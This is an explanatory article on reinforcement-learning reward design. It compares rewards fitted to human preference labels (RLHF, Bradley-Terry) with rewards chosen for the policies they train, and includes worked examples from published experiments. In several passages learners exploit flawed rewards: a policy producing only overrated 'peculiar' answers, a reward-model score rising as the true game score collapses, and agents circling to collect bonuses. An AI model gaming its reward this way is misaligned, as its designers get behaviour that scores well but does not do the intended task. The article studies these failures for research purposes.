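# Training reward functions for the policies they produce rather than for label accuracy

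## What a reward function does and the two ways to choose one

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what a learning system does. It is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, as training makes high-scoring behaviour more common and low-scoring behaviour rarer. One way to choose a reward function is to collect human judgements, usually choices between two answers, and fit a function that predicts them, which gives a label-fitted reward. The other is to pick a function because a system trained on it behaves well, which gives an outcome-trained reward. The two can differ, because an outcome-trained reward may give a low score to something people like if the low score speeds up learning. A designer can also keep two functions, one as a record of what people want and another for training.

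### Rewards, policies and returns

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic terms with a thermostat. The learner (the system under training) observes the room temperature and turns the heater on or off. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses, for instance "on below 70°F, otherwise off"; in general, a policy gives each possible action a probability. At every step the learner receives a reward, here 1 if the room is within 2 degrees of 70°F and 0 if not. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as one now. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Policy gradient methods approach it in small steps. The learner samples some actions, and the algorithm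 compares the reward of each with the average, then adjusts the policy to make the better-than-average actions more likely and the others less likely.

For a language model, the prompt replaces the room temperature, and the whole answer counts as one action, with a single reward at the end and usually no discounting. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy gradient method now standard for such models. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's mean.

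The reward does not have to match what the designer wants. Suppose the thermostat starts in a freezing room and switches the heater on and off at random. It hardly ever gets near 70°F, so nearly every reward is 0 and the algorithm has little to compare. The designer could give a reward of 0.2 for reaching 60°F, even though 60°F is not the goal. Researchers call this shaping, which means using reward to guide learning rather than to express what the designer wants. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learner, Bob, through reward alone. The paper distinguishes two roles of reward, defining the task and laying the "bread crumbs" that help Bob learn it, and studies only the first.

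Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a reward function and a discount rule can reproduce preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and gambles between histories if and only if those preferences meet five conditions. Four are the usual axioms of expected-utility theory. The fifth requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in utility between them by a discount factor that depends only on that step. The resulting reward is unique up to scale, so under those conditions a reader could work back from the reward to the preferences.

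Some tasks fall outside. Abel and colleagues construct an environment with two states and two actions in each, where the designer accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally good makes the unacceptable one just as good. (If the three may differ a little in value, a suitable reward exists again.)

These theorems concern which reward functions rank policies correctly. They don't address whether a learner with a limited budget will find the highest-ranked policy, or how long that will take. This is why it can make sense to choose a reward function by the policies it produces.

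### From human comparisons to a trained policy

For many tasks, nobody can write down the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the learner's behaviour, asked which was better, and fitted a reward function to the choices. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

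Language-model developers adopted the method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They first trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate answers that hired labellers had written, and then applied the method's three steps.

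1. Collect comparisons. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.
2. Fit a reward model. This is a language model whose last layer outputs one number for a prompt and an answer, in place of the next word. The fitting pushes the number for the preferred answer above the number for the rejected one.
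3. Train the policy on the reward model's scores, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, here the imitation-trained one.

For each answer the learner receives

reward = r(answer) − β · log( probability under the policy / probability under the reference model ).

If training has made an answer ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, the penalty is 2.3β. Averaged over the policy's answers, the penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is needed because the reward model has learned from a limited range of answers, and a policy whose answers are very different can score highly for text that no labeller would like. Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, which was trained with this recipe, to those of plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the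 time.

Besides human comparisons, reward today can come from a program that checks the answer or a language model that grades it against a list of criteria, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* explains. Preference reward models remain attractive for open-ended tasks, where no program can verify the answer.

### The Bradley-Terry model and ranking accuracy

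Fitting a reward model requires a link between scores and choices. The usual one comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If answer a has score 2 and answer b has score 1, the difference is 1 and sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose a 73% of the time. Fitting means adjusting r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log P over the pairs. This pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the labeller chose a, and 1.31 if the labeller chose b.

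The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, while scores of 4 and 2 give 0.88. Adding the same number to every score therefore changes no prediction, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labellers' own answers averaged 0. In this model, "strength of preference" means only how reliably people pick one answer over the other. To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a labeller answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability at or below 0.95.

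Researchers commonly judge a finished reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of labelled comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer higher. The InstructGPT reward models reached 72.4% on comparisons from labellers whose choices were used in training and 69.6% on comparisons from other labellers. Perfect accuracy was impossible because the labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

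*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy formally. It assumes a ground-truth reward, a function that represents what is really wanted. The paper's experiments use another learned model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth, since asking people about every answer would cost too much. Accuracy is the probability that the reward model orders a pair of answers, drawn from some distribution, as the ground truth does. It therefore depends on which pairs are drawn, and a model can do well on a benchmark's answers but badly on those that the policy produces during training. Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so halving every score changes the predicted probabilities but leaves accuracy unchanged.

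### Two selection rules

Training the learner on a reward function r produces a policy, π(r). The designer judges that policy by an outer objective, U, such as the share of users who prefer its answers or its score in a game. In this notation, the two ways to choose r are as follows.

| | Fit the labels | Optimise the result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Choose r to minimise the average of −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) | Choose r to maximise U(π(r)) |
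| What the designer needs | Labelled comparisons | A learner to train and a way to measure U |
| Work to check one candidate r | One pass over the labels | A training run, then an evaluation |

The right-hand rule is a two-level problem. The inner level is ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed r. The outer level searches for the best r, and it can judge a candidate only after the inner level has trained a policy on it. This search is called the optimal reward problem. It is awkward because r affects U only through the policy. To decide whether to raise or lower a score, the designer has to know how the change would alter learning and how the resulting policy would then do on U. Trying candidates one by one requires a training run for each. Some algorithms need less computation, but they still have to estimate this chain of effects.

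The best r therefore also depends on the learning context: the algorithm, its settings, the starting policy and the environment. For example, the 0.2 for reaching 60°F helps a thermostat that starts with a random policy but is useless to one that already keeps the room at 70°F. The prediction error in the left-hand column depends only on r and the labels, so it is the same whichever learner trains on r afterwards.

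*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that designers fit the reward to predict comparisons but then use it to train an agent, and that this mismatch may lead to suboptimal policies. A reward fitted to comparisons can also train an agent better than the true score does. In the racing game Enduro, a learner has to overtake other cars, which it rarely manages by chance. Christiano and colleagues found that their labellers tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the policy trained on the fitted reward outperformed one trained on the game's real score. The labels happened to provide shaping, or credit for partial progress, because of how people judged the clips. The fitting rule was not designed to produce shaping, and would have reproduced an unhelpful labelling habit just as faithfully.

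### Three practices that look alike

The literature uses similar words for quite different procedures, so it helps to ask what number the designer is improving when adjusting r.

**Fitting labels on a fixed dataset.** The designer gathers comparisons, fits r, freezes it and trains the policy. InstructGPT came close to this, since most of its comparisons were between answers from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning. But the policy changes during training and begins to do things that nobody has labelled. Christiano and colleagues tested this by gathering all their labels at the start. In the table-tennis game Pong, the fitted reward sometimes captured only part of the real one, so the policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies.

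**Fitting labels on the current policy's own answers.** Christiano and colleagues' main method avoids that failure by refitting the reward function during policy training, as people compare clips of the policy's latest behaviour. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) similarly updates the reward model after each policy update so that it stays accurate on the new policy's responses. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) has the two-level form. Its inner level trains a policy, and its outer level fits the reward to preference labels on pairs of behaviour segments drawn from that policy, with 500 comparisons in all. The policy determines which examples need a judgement in each of these methods, but all three still optimise r to fit those judgements. That fit would not distinguish between two reward functions that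 predicted the labels equally well, even if one trained a good policy in a day and the other took a month.

Only methods that optimise U itself, the score of the finished policy, are outcome training in the full sense. *From Data to Rewards* (2025) does this with a set of high-quality examples, and needs no initial reward function or labelled comparisons. Its inner level trains a model by policy gradient, and its outer level searches for the reward under which the trained model makes the examples most probable.

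A reward function can be tested by the policy it produces without being trained that way. *EnGRICH* (2026) compares four frozen reward models by training a policy on each for 100 steps of GRPO, with the same starting point, prompts and settings, so that only the reward model differs. Evaluators that were not used in training then assess the finished policies. This measures U(π(r)) for four reward functions that had already been built by other means, and it changes none of them. A designer who kept the one with the best result would be selecting by outcome, but from only four candidates.

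The "outcome reward models" that Lambert describes are also label-fitted rewards, though their name may suggest otherwise. They learn to predict whether a solution to, say, a mathematics problem will end in the correct answer. "Outcome" here means the result of the solution, not of the training run.

The choice between the two rules depends on three empirical questions. Does a reward model with higher ranking accuracy train a better policy? Does a reward chosen for its results with one learner and one measure U keep its advantage when the learner, the environment or the judge changes? If a search was allowed to distort the scores to improve learning, can a reader still infer from them what people prefer and how strongly?

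## The case for fitting rewards to human judgements

In their textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to use reward to communicate what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. Their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of chess, where the designer should reward only winning, because a learner that also earns reward for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them at the cost of losing the game. The designer can instead put knowledge about good play into the starting policy or the learner's initial estimates of how much reward each position will lead to.

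Knox, in the talk *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, turns this advice into a definition. A reward function is perfectly aligned if it ranks outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, in the same order as the person whose goals matter. For example, a designer might want a learner to reach a goal square in a grid as fast as possible. A reward of −1 for every step the learner takes to get there is aligned, because the return is then minus the travel time. If the reward is instead +1 for each step towards the goal, the learner can collect it forever by stepping away and back again.

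Sutton, Barto and Knox mostly have handwritten rewards in mind, and Knox remarks that the fitted function in RLHF is not a reward function in the usual sense. Label fitting is used when nobody can write the aligned function down. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) therefore splits the work into two stages, first learning from feedback what the user wants and then using reinforcement learning to learn how to achieve it. The first stage produces a preference record, a reward function that one can read as a statement of what people want and how strongly. There are four main arguments for wanting one.

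### What a preference record is good for

A reward function can be checked against human judgements without training a policy. Knox compares a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. If each stretch of progress earns +1 and a crash earns -1, a car that crashes after four stretches ends with +3 and the parked car with 0. Of nine published reward functions for autonomous driving that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash the higher return.

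*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns such checks into a score. For example, if a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, then a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Someone who would rather stay parked than take that gamble disagrees with the reward on that pair. The score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, with a correction for ties, and 1 is perfect agreement. If they agree with the reward on the other five pairs among the four options, the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Lowering the return for a crash below −90 would fix the disagreement.

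An outcome-trained reward cannot be tested this way. If the designer gave a popular answer a low score to speed up learning, a person's preference for that answer does not show that the score is wrong, and only another training run could show that.

**A reward fitted to human judgements can be reused.** Leike and colleagues point out that a designer can keep the reward model and replace the learner with a more capable one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows what can go wrong if the reward is right only about the best option. Suppose the user ranks three states A > B > C, and the fitted reward ranks them A > C > B. The learner goes to A, so the trained policy does well on any test. If A later becomes unreachable, the same reward sends the learner to C, the worst state. Comparing B with C would have exposed the mistake, even though that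 comparison didn't affect the learner's choice while A was reachable.

**Fitting rewards to human judgements helps locate errors.** A trained policy can be bad because the reward is wrong or because training failed. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment on Atari video games in which a new learner trained on a frozen reward model. Its reward-model score rose while its actual game score collapsed. Training had evidently worked, so the reward was at fault. Low scores on both would have suggested a training problem, which more labels would not fix. When a designer selects r by U(π(r)) alone, a poor result doesn't show whether the reward or the training was at fault.

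Leike and colleagues concede that even a correct reward can produce a bad policy, for example because rewards are too sparse or the learner explores too little. The reward model might then have to be tailored to the learner's weaknesses, "rather than just purely capturing the human's intentions". A designer who does this gives up some of the advantages above.

**People can inspect the reward and argue with it.** Suppose a completed trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. Driving then has the same expected return as staying parked when one trip in six ends in a crash. A passenger or a regulator can reject that trade-off without knowing any machine learning. Knox makes the same calculation for published driving rewards, expresses the result in kilometres per collision, and compares it with the records of human drivers, including drunk teenagers.

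Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a way to build rewards that are easy to read. The designer picks a few measurable outcomes, such as trip time and cost, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. To set the weights, a person compares pairs of invented trips and says which trip in each pair is better. The method chooses each pair so that either answer rules out a large part of the remaining weightings. A drawback is that a mistaken answer would go unnoticed, because no answer can contradict the earlier ones.

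This argument is much weaker for the reward models used with language models, which are large neural networks with no short list of weights to read. People can still examine the scores these models give to particular answers, but doing so is closer to what the first argument describes than to reading a document.

### What comparisons can and cannot fix

Labelled comparisons can be used to predict preferences between answers that nobody has compared. Suppose that labellers shown answers to one prompt choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A must score 1 more than B, and B must score 2 more than C, so the model predicts that labellers will choose A over C 95% of the time. New labels can test this prediction. If labellers chose A over C only 80% of the time, no three scores would fit all the data.

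| Answer | Score | The same score plus 100 | Difference from the group's mean, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 103 | +1.33 |
| B | 2 | 102 | +0.33 |
| C | 0 | 100 | −1.67 |

The second and third columns predict the same choices, and the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, as *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) notes. Labellers compare answers to the same prompt, so the constant can't be worked out from their choices. If answer D to another prompt has a score of 5, we can't tell from the scores whether D is better than A. Three excellent answers to one prompt and three harmful answers to another could have the same scores.

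The reward model's constant doesn't matter when training a language model on single answers, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean and the learner receives the values in the last column whatever the constant is. But it matters to anyone who reads the scores as a record of how good things are, because the scores have no common zero point.

A similar constant can do real damage in tasks with many steps. If two clips of a robot last equally long, adding 2 to the reward for every step changes neither comparison nor prediction. But suppose the task is to leave a maze and the true reward is −1 per step. After the shift each step earns +1, and the learner does best by never leaving. Knox gives the condition under which such shifts are safe: all possible runs from a given state must have the same length. (The constant is not the only gap. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*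 (2022) proves that the usual model of human choice can fail to identify the underlying reward in several settings, even with unlimited data.)

Comparisons also determine the difference in score between two answers only if a chain of comparisons connects them. If nobody had compared C with anything, its score would depend entirely on how the reward model generalises from other answers.

### Preferences that no reward can express

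Even with perfect data, a fitted reward function would miss some preferences. Abel and colleagues consider three ways to state a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of runs. For each, they prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the current state and action. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do. The reward depends on the learner's square and its next move but not on its previous moves, so it cannot make the four consistent policies better than all the others. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and some of the sets were inexpressible under nearly every setting they tried.

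They also prove that a reward can express some tasks in each of several environments separately, but no single reward can express them in all of those environments. The designer may therefore need to know where the learner will operate.

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories, without reference to any environment, so a reward that captures those preferences applies in any environment. If the reward may depend on the whole history, the four expected-utility axioms are enough to guarantee that such a reward exists. The reward for a step is then the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. A reward model for language reads the whole prompt and answer, so the problem with the grid does not arise within a single answer.

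Constraints are harder to accommodate. Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use, and they show separately that a goal with a constraint on an average can violate the axioms. Suppose the taxi's designer wants as much value as possible, provided that average energy use is at most 2 units. A slow plan yields a value of 1 and uses 2 units, while a fast plan yields 10 and uses 3. The designer prefers the slow plan because the fast one breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss each day decides whether the taxi follows its plan or stays parked, yielding no value and using no energy. The slow plan then averages a value of 0.5 and uses 1 unit of energy, while the fast plan averages 5 and uses 1.5 units. Both are within the limit, so the designer now prefers the fast plan.

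Adding the same coin toss to both options reversed the preference. This violates expected-utility theory, so no reward can represent the goal, even one that depends on the full history. An outcome-trained reward is also a single number and has the same limits on what it can express. But its outer objective U can be any measurement of the finished policy, including one with a constraint.

### When a small error means a small loss

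The best theoretical support for label fitting is a short proof. Suppose the fitted reward is within ε of the ground-truth reward for every possible output, and training finds the best policy under the fitted reward. Then that policy's ground-truth reward is at most 2ε below that of the truly best policy. The fitted reward can overrate the chosen policy by at most ε and underrate the best policy by at most ε, so if the gap were larger than 2ε, the best policy would have the higher fitted reward and training would have chosen it instead.

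The argument depends on the fitted reward being accurate for every possible output. Designers normally measure the average error on labelled data, which can be small even when the error on a rare kind of output is large. Suppose the fitted reward correctly gives a score of 5 to 99.9% of the answers in the data, but gives 10 to the remaining 0.1%, which are of a peculiar kind that deserves 0. The average error is only 0.01. Ranking accuracy is also high, since a random pair includes a peculiar answer only about 0.2% of the time. Yet a policy that maximises the fitted reward will produce only peculiar answers, so its true score will be 0 when it could have been 5.

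The KL penalty helps, but how much depends on its weight β. If the reference model produces peculiar answers as rarely as they appear in the data, the best policy under the penalised reward produces them 13% of the time at β = 1 and 96% of the time at β = 0.5.

A condition on coverage is missing. Let K be the largest ratio of an output's frequency under the trained policy to its frequency in the data. The policy's average reward error is then at most K times the average error on the data. In the example, a policy that always gives peculiar answers has K = 1,000, so the bound is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, which equals the overestimate. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a similar bound and calls the coverage term an amplification factor. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human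 Feedback* (2026), the worst case for a given average error is that error times a coverage ratio, and, as in the example, the error is concentrated where data are rare relative to the policy's behaviour.

Gleave and colleagues prove a version for tasks with many steps. They measure the distance D between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, after removing differences that could never change which policy is best. If no transition is more than K times as likely under either reward's optimal policy as in the data used to measure D, then

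loss ≤ 16 · K · (size of the true reward) · D / (1 − γ).

The bound holds even for environments the designer has not seen, as long as the coverage condition also holds. It can be very loose, though. With 100 states, 4 actions and data spread evenly over all transitions, K can be as high as 40,000.

More labels do not remove the need for coverage. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The fitted weights then converge on the true ones, at least in the directions that the comparisons cover. Yet for any number of comparisons above one, there are cases where the policy that picks the highest-scoring answer earns, on average, at least 0.1 less true reward than the best policy. The paper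 proposes pessimism, which means marking down answers that the data represent poorly. Under a coverage assumption, the shortfall then shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

Pessimism requires less of the data, but in the analysis of *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), the learner has to know the reference policy and have a useful upper bound on how far its class of reward models falls short of the truth. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) instead addresses the problem by choosing which outputs to label. Its bound has one term for the remaining reward error and one for coverage, and the paper concentrates on coverage because that term can be arbitrarily large. The outputs that most need labels come from a policy that does not exist yet, which again favours collecting comparisons while the policy trains.

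Under all these bounds, a reward close to the truth guarantees a good optimal policy if coverage is adequate, but a reward far from the truth does not guarantee a bad one. Gleave and colleagues give the extreme case of an environment where actions don't affect what happens next, so every policy earns the same return whatever reward it was trained on. Even in less extreme environments, a reward that records preferences poorly may train a good policy.

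## The case for choosing rewards by the behaviour they produce

A reward can train good behaviour even when it differs from the goal that the behaviour serves. Natural selection favours animals that leave many offspring, yet hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, suggest that evolution made such activities rewarding because animals that learned from these rewards left more offspring. A designer can likewise choose a reward function by how well a learner does with it.

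### The optimal reward problem

A year later, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, restated the idea as a search problem:

r* = argmax over r ∈ R of E_{M∼P} E_{h∼⟨A(r), M⟩} [ F(h) ]

- A is the learner, with its algorithm and settings, and A(r) is the same learner using the reward function r.
- R is the space of reward functions that the designer searches.
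- P is a probability distribution over environments, and M is one environment from it.
- h is the history of the learner's whole lifetime in M. The notation ⟨A(r), M⟩ stands for the distribution of histories that this learner produces in this environment.
- F is the fitness function, which gives each history a score.
- The two E's are averages, one over environments and one over chance events within an environment.

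The best reward, r*, is therefore the one whose learner has the highest expected fitness. F serves as the outer objective U, but it scores behaviour during learning as well as the finished policy. A learner that spends half its lifetime finding out where the food is gets a low score even if it behaves perfectly afterwards. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) also includes the learning period by using the return over a lifetime of many episodes as the objective, which counts the benefit that exploring in one episode can bring in a later one.

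If R includes the designer's own reward, r* can't do worse than that reward, because r* has the highest average fitness in R. This guarantee applies only to average fitness for the learner A and the environments in P. It also assumes that the search finds the best reward in R, whereas real searches try a limited number of candidates and estimate their fitness by simulation.

Learning is split between the search over rewards, which can pick up whatever is the same in all the environments, and the learner, which has to find out what is particular to its own environment. For example, a reward can make water attractive, but the learner has to find out which corner the water is in.

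### The Hungry-Thirsty experiment

Singh, Lewis and Barto tested the idea in a simulated 6 × 6 grid with internal walls. Food is in one corner and water in another, and their positions vary between environments. Eating works only when the learner isn't thirsty, and it relieves hunger for one step. After the learner drinks, thirst returns with a probability of 10% at each step. The designer's score is the number of steps on which the learner isn't hungry, so thirst affects the score only by preventing the learner from eating.

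The learner used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of the return from each action in each state and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It lived for 75,000 steps. The reward could depend only on hunger and thirst, so a reward function was a set of four numbers between −1 and 1, and Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 of them. This was the best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
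|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Sated | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The designer's aim explains why both numbers in the bottom row are higher than both in the top row, but not the other differences.

The first is the gap of 0.04 between being hungry and thirsty and being hungry but not thirsty. The designer is indifferent between these two states, but the gap gives the learner an immediate reason to drink, so it doesn't have to discover that drinking leads to eating later. Every reward that beat the best thirst-blind reward penalised thirst, and performance peaked with a penalty of 0.04. A drink keeps thirst away for about ten steps, which saves the learner about 0.4 if it stays hungry, a little less than the 0.5 for one sated step. Some other rewards kept the learner free of thirst for much longer, but made avoiding thirst so attractive that the learner didn't eat often enough.

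The top row is also negative, although the designer gives hungry steps 0. The learner's estimates start near 0, so after an action earns a negative reward, untried actions look better, which encourages exploration. A reward that was positive when the agent was sated and 0 otherwise, the most literal translation of the designer's aim, did very poorly, presumably because it lacked this effect.

Finally, the best reward gives 1.0 for being sated and thirsty but only 0.5 for being sated and not thirsty, as if thirst were a good thing after a meal. This gap does almost nothing. The learner can't eat while thirsty, so it is sated and thirsty only when thirst happens to return just as it eats, which is 10% of the time whatever its policy. On average, the two numbers amount to a reward of 0.55 for eating, and setting both to 0.55 would leave the same policy best. Singh and colleagues left the sated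 states out of their analysis of thirst because they were so rare. (Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, later used a modified version of this game to test whether good rewards stay good with other learners.)

In another experiment, the learner has to open boxes to get food. In one version, the boxes are empty for the first 10,000 steps of its life and contain food for the next 10,000. The best of 54,000 rewards gave −0.01 when a hungry learner had just opened a box and −0.05 at most other hungry moments. Learners with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which earned them no fitness, and ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. Learners with the best reward based only on hunger still had to learn then that boxes lead to food.

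### When the best reward reverses the designer's ranking

In Hungry-Thirsty, the best reward adds distinctions that the designer doesn't make, but it still rewards being sated more than being hungry. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gives an example where the best reward contradicts the designer's preferences. A learner on a grid can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or fish, worth 1. Worms are easy to get, but to catch a fish the learner has to carry a worm past some barriers to the water without eating it. Sorg varied the number of steps available and searched for the best reward each time.

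| Steps available | Best reward for eating a worm | Best reward for eating a fish |
|---|---|---|
| Under 12,000 | Slightly positive | Zero |
| 12,000 to 25,000 | Strongly positive | Strongly negative |
| 26,000 or more | Strongly negative | Strongly positive |

Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps. A learner with between 12,000 and 25,000 steps has time to learn it but not to benefit from it, so the best reward keeps the learner away from fish, even though the designer values fish 25 times as much as worms. With more time, learning to fish is worthwhile, and the best reward punishes eating worms because a learner that eats its bait never learns to fish.

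The reversal in the middle row gained little, since the best reward was only slightly better than the designer's own up to 25,000 steps. Sorg had already added the most helpful constant to the designer's reward, so the comparison was fair. The large gain came from a negative reward for worms, which made fishing worthwhile from 26,000 steps instead of the 40,000 needed with the designer's reward. Beyond that point, the advantage levelled off at the value of about 450 fish.

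The switch also depended on the learner. If it took random actions more often, it was more likely to eat the bait by accident, and the best reward favoured worms for longer. A reader could not tell from the reward function alone whether the designer preferred worms or the learner often acted at random.

### Why only a limited learner gains

Sorg explains that a reward other than the designer's own can produce better behaviour, by the designer's measure, because the learner is limited. An unlimited learner given the designer's own reward would follow the rule for choosing actions from the history so far that has the highest expected score on that measure. A different reward could not improve on this, because no other rule scores higher.

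An unlimited learner must make the best possible use of its observations from the first step, including when it decides how much to explore. The Hungry-Thirsty learner would find the best policy under a literal reward if it lived long enough, but it counts as limited because it loses fitness in the meantime. Limits on planning or memory can do more lasting damage, because more experience doesn't remove them.

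Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this with a simulated bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors on a 3 × 3 grid. There is one worm at a time. When the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors.

In the first experiment, the bird could see the worm, which was never more than eight steps away, but could only plan a fixed number of steps ahead. With a planning depth of 0, the bird moved at random, so the reward made no difference. At depth 8 or more, the designer's reward of 1 per worm was already optimal. At depths in between, a better reward helped, and at some of them it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

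In the second experiment, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead, but it couldn't see the worm until they were in the same place and couldn't remember which corridors it had just checked. The search could combine two rewards, one for eating and one for doing something the bird hadn't done recently in its current position. This novelty reward equals 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. The best combination weighted eating at 0.147 and novelty at 0.989.

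| Learner | Worms per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Limited, with the designer's reward | 0.09 |
| Moving at random | 60 |
| Limited, with the best reward found | 745 |
| Remembers which corridors it has checked | 1,153 |

These are averages over 200 runs of 200,000 steps each, so the bird with the designer's reward ate fewer than two worms per run. It did far worse than a bird with no goal at all because its model of the world was wrong. After finding a worm in a corridor, it expected another there and kept going back, although none could appear there until it had eaten elsewhere. The novelty reward made it visit the other corridors, so it ate nearly two thirds as many worms as a bird with a proper memory, even though its model was still just as wrong.

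A third experiment had a dark room in the middle of the grid, where the bird couldn't tell two squares apart. With the designer's reward, the bird kept walking in and out of the room, expecting to come out on the other side, and ate 138 worms per 10,000 steps. The best reward penalised the bird for being in places where its predictions had been poor. With that reward, the bird took the long way round and ate 895 worms, close to the 903 eaten under the best policy that avoids the room.

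The size of these gains is weak evidence of how much a typical learner would benefit, because the researchers built each environment to expose a particular weakness and gave the search a type of reward they expected to compensate for it. They also tried a standard test problem, Acrobot, where the learner must swing a two-jointed arm up to a certain height. The usual reward is −1 per step until it succeeds. Adding a reward for the height of the tip helped every version of the learner except the coarsest. This is better evidence, although height is still a fairly obvious thing to reward.

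The argument about unlimited learners also assumes a single learner. In *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014) studied pairs of learners that share a goal but can't communicate. Even with a perfect model of the environment, each learner has to guess what the other will do. The pairs worked together better when each learner had its own reward than when both had the team's reward, partly because they could specialise in different roles.

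### A bonus that helps a weak planner and ruins a strong one

A reward that compensates for a learner's weakness can do harm once the learner no longer has that weakness. Suppose a learner starts in state S. Action A earns 1 point and ends the task. Action B earns 0 points and leads to state M, where the learner can either finish the task for 10 points or return to S for 0. The designer wants the learner to earn as many points as possible.

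A one-step planner looks only at the next reward, so it takes A and earns 1. If the designer adds a bonus of 2 for entering M, the planner compares 1 with 2 and takes B. It then compares 10 with 0 and finishes. The designer, who doesn't count the bonus, gets 10.

Now give the same reward to a planner that looks ahead without limit and has a discount factor of 0.99. Going to M and finishing is worth 2 + 0.99 × 10 = 11.9. But the planner can also return to S and collect the bonus again every second step, which is worth

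2 + 2 × 0.99² + 2 × 0.99⁴ + … = 2 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 100.5.

It circles between S and M forever, and the designer gets nothing.

| | Designer's reward | With the bonus of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One-step planner | 1 | 10 |
| Full planner | 10 | 0 |

Changing the size of the bonus doesn't help, because the one-step planner needs a bonus above 1 to choose B, but the full planner starts circling if the bonus is above about 0.2.

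This bonus is a reward distortion, a difference between the reward and the designer's aims that can change which policy is best. Sorg recounts a real case of the same mistake, a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a learner to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They gave it a small reward for moving in the right direction but no matching penalty for moving away, so the bicycle went in circles.

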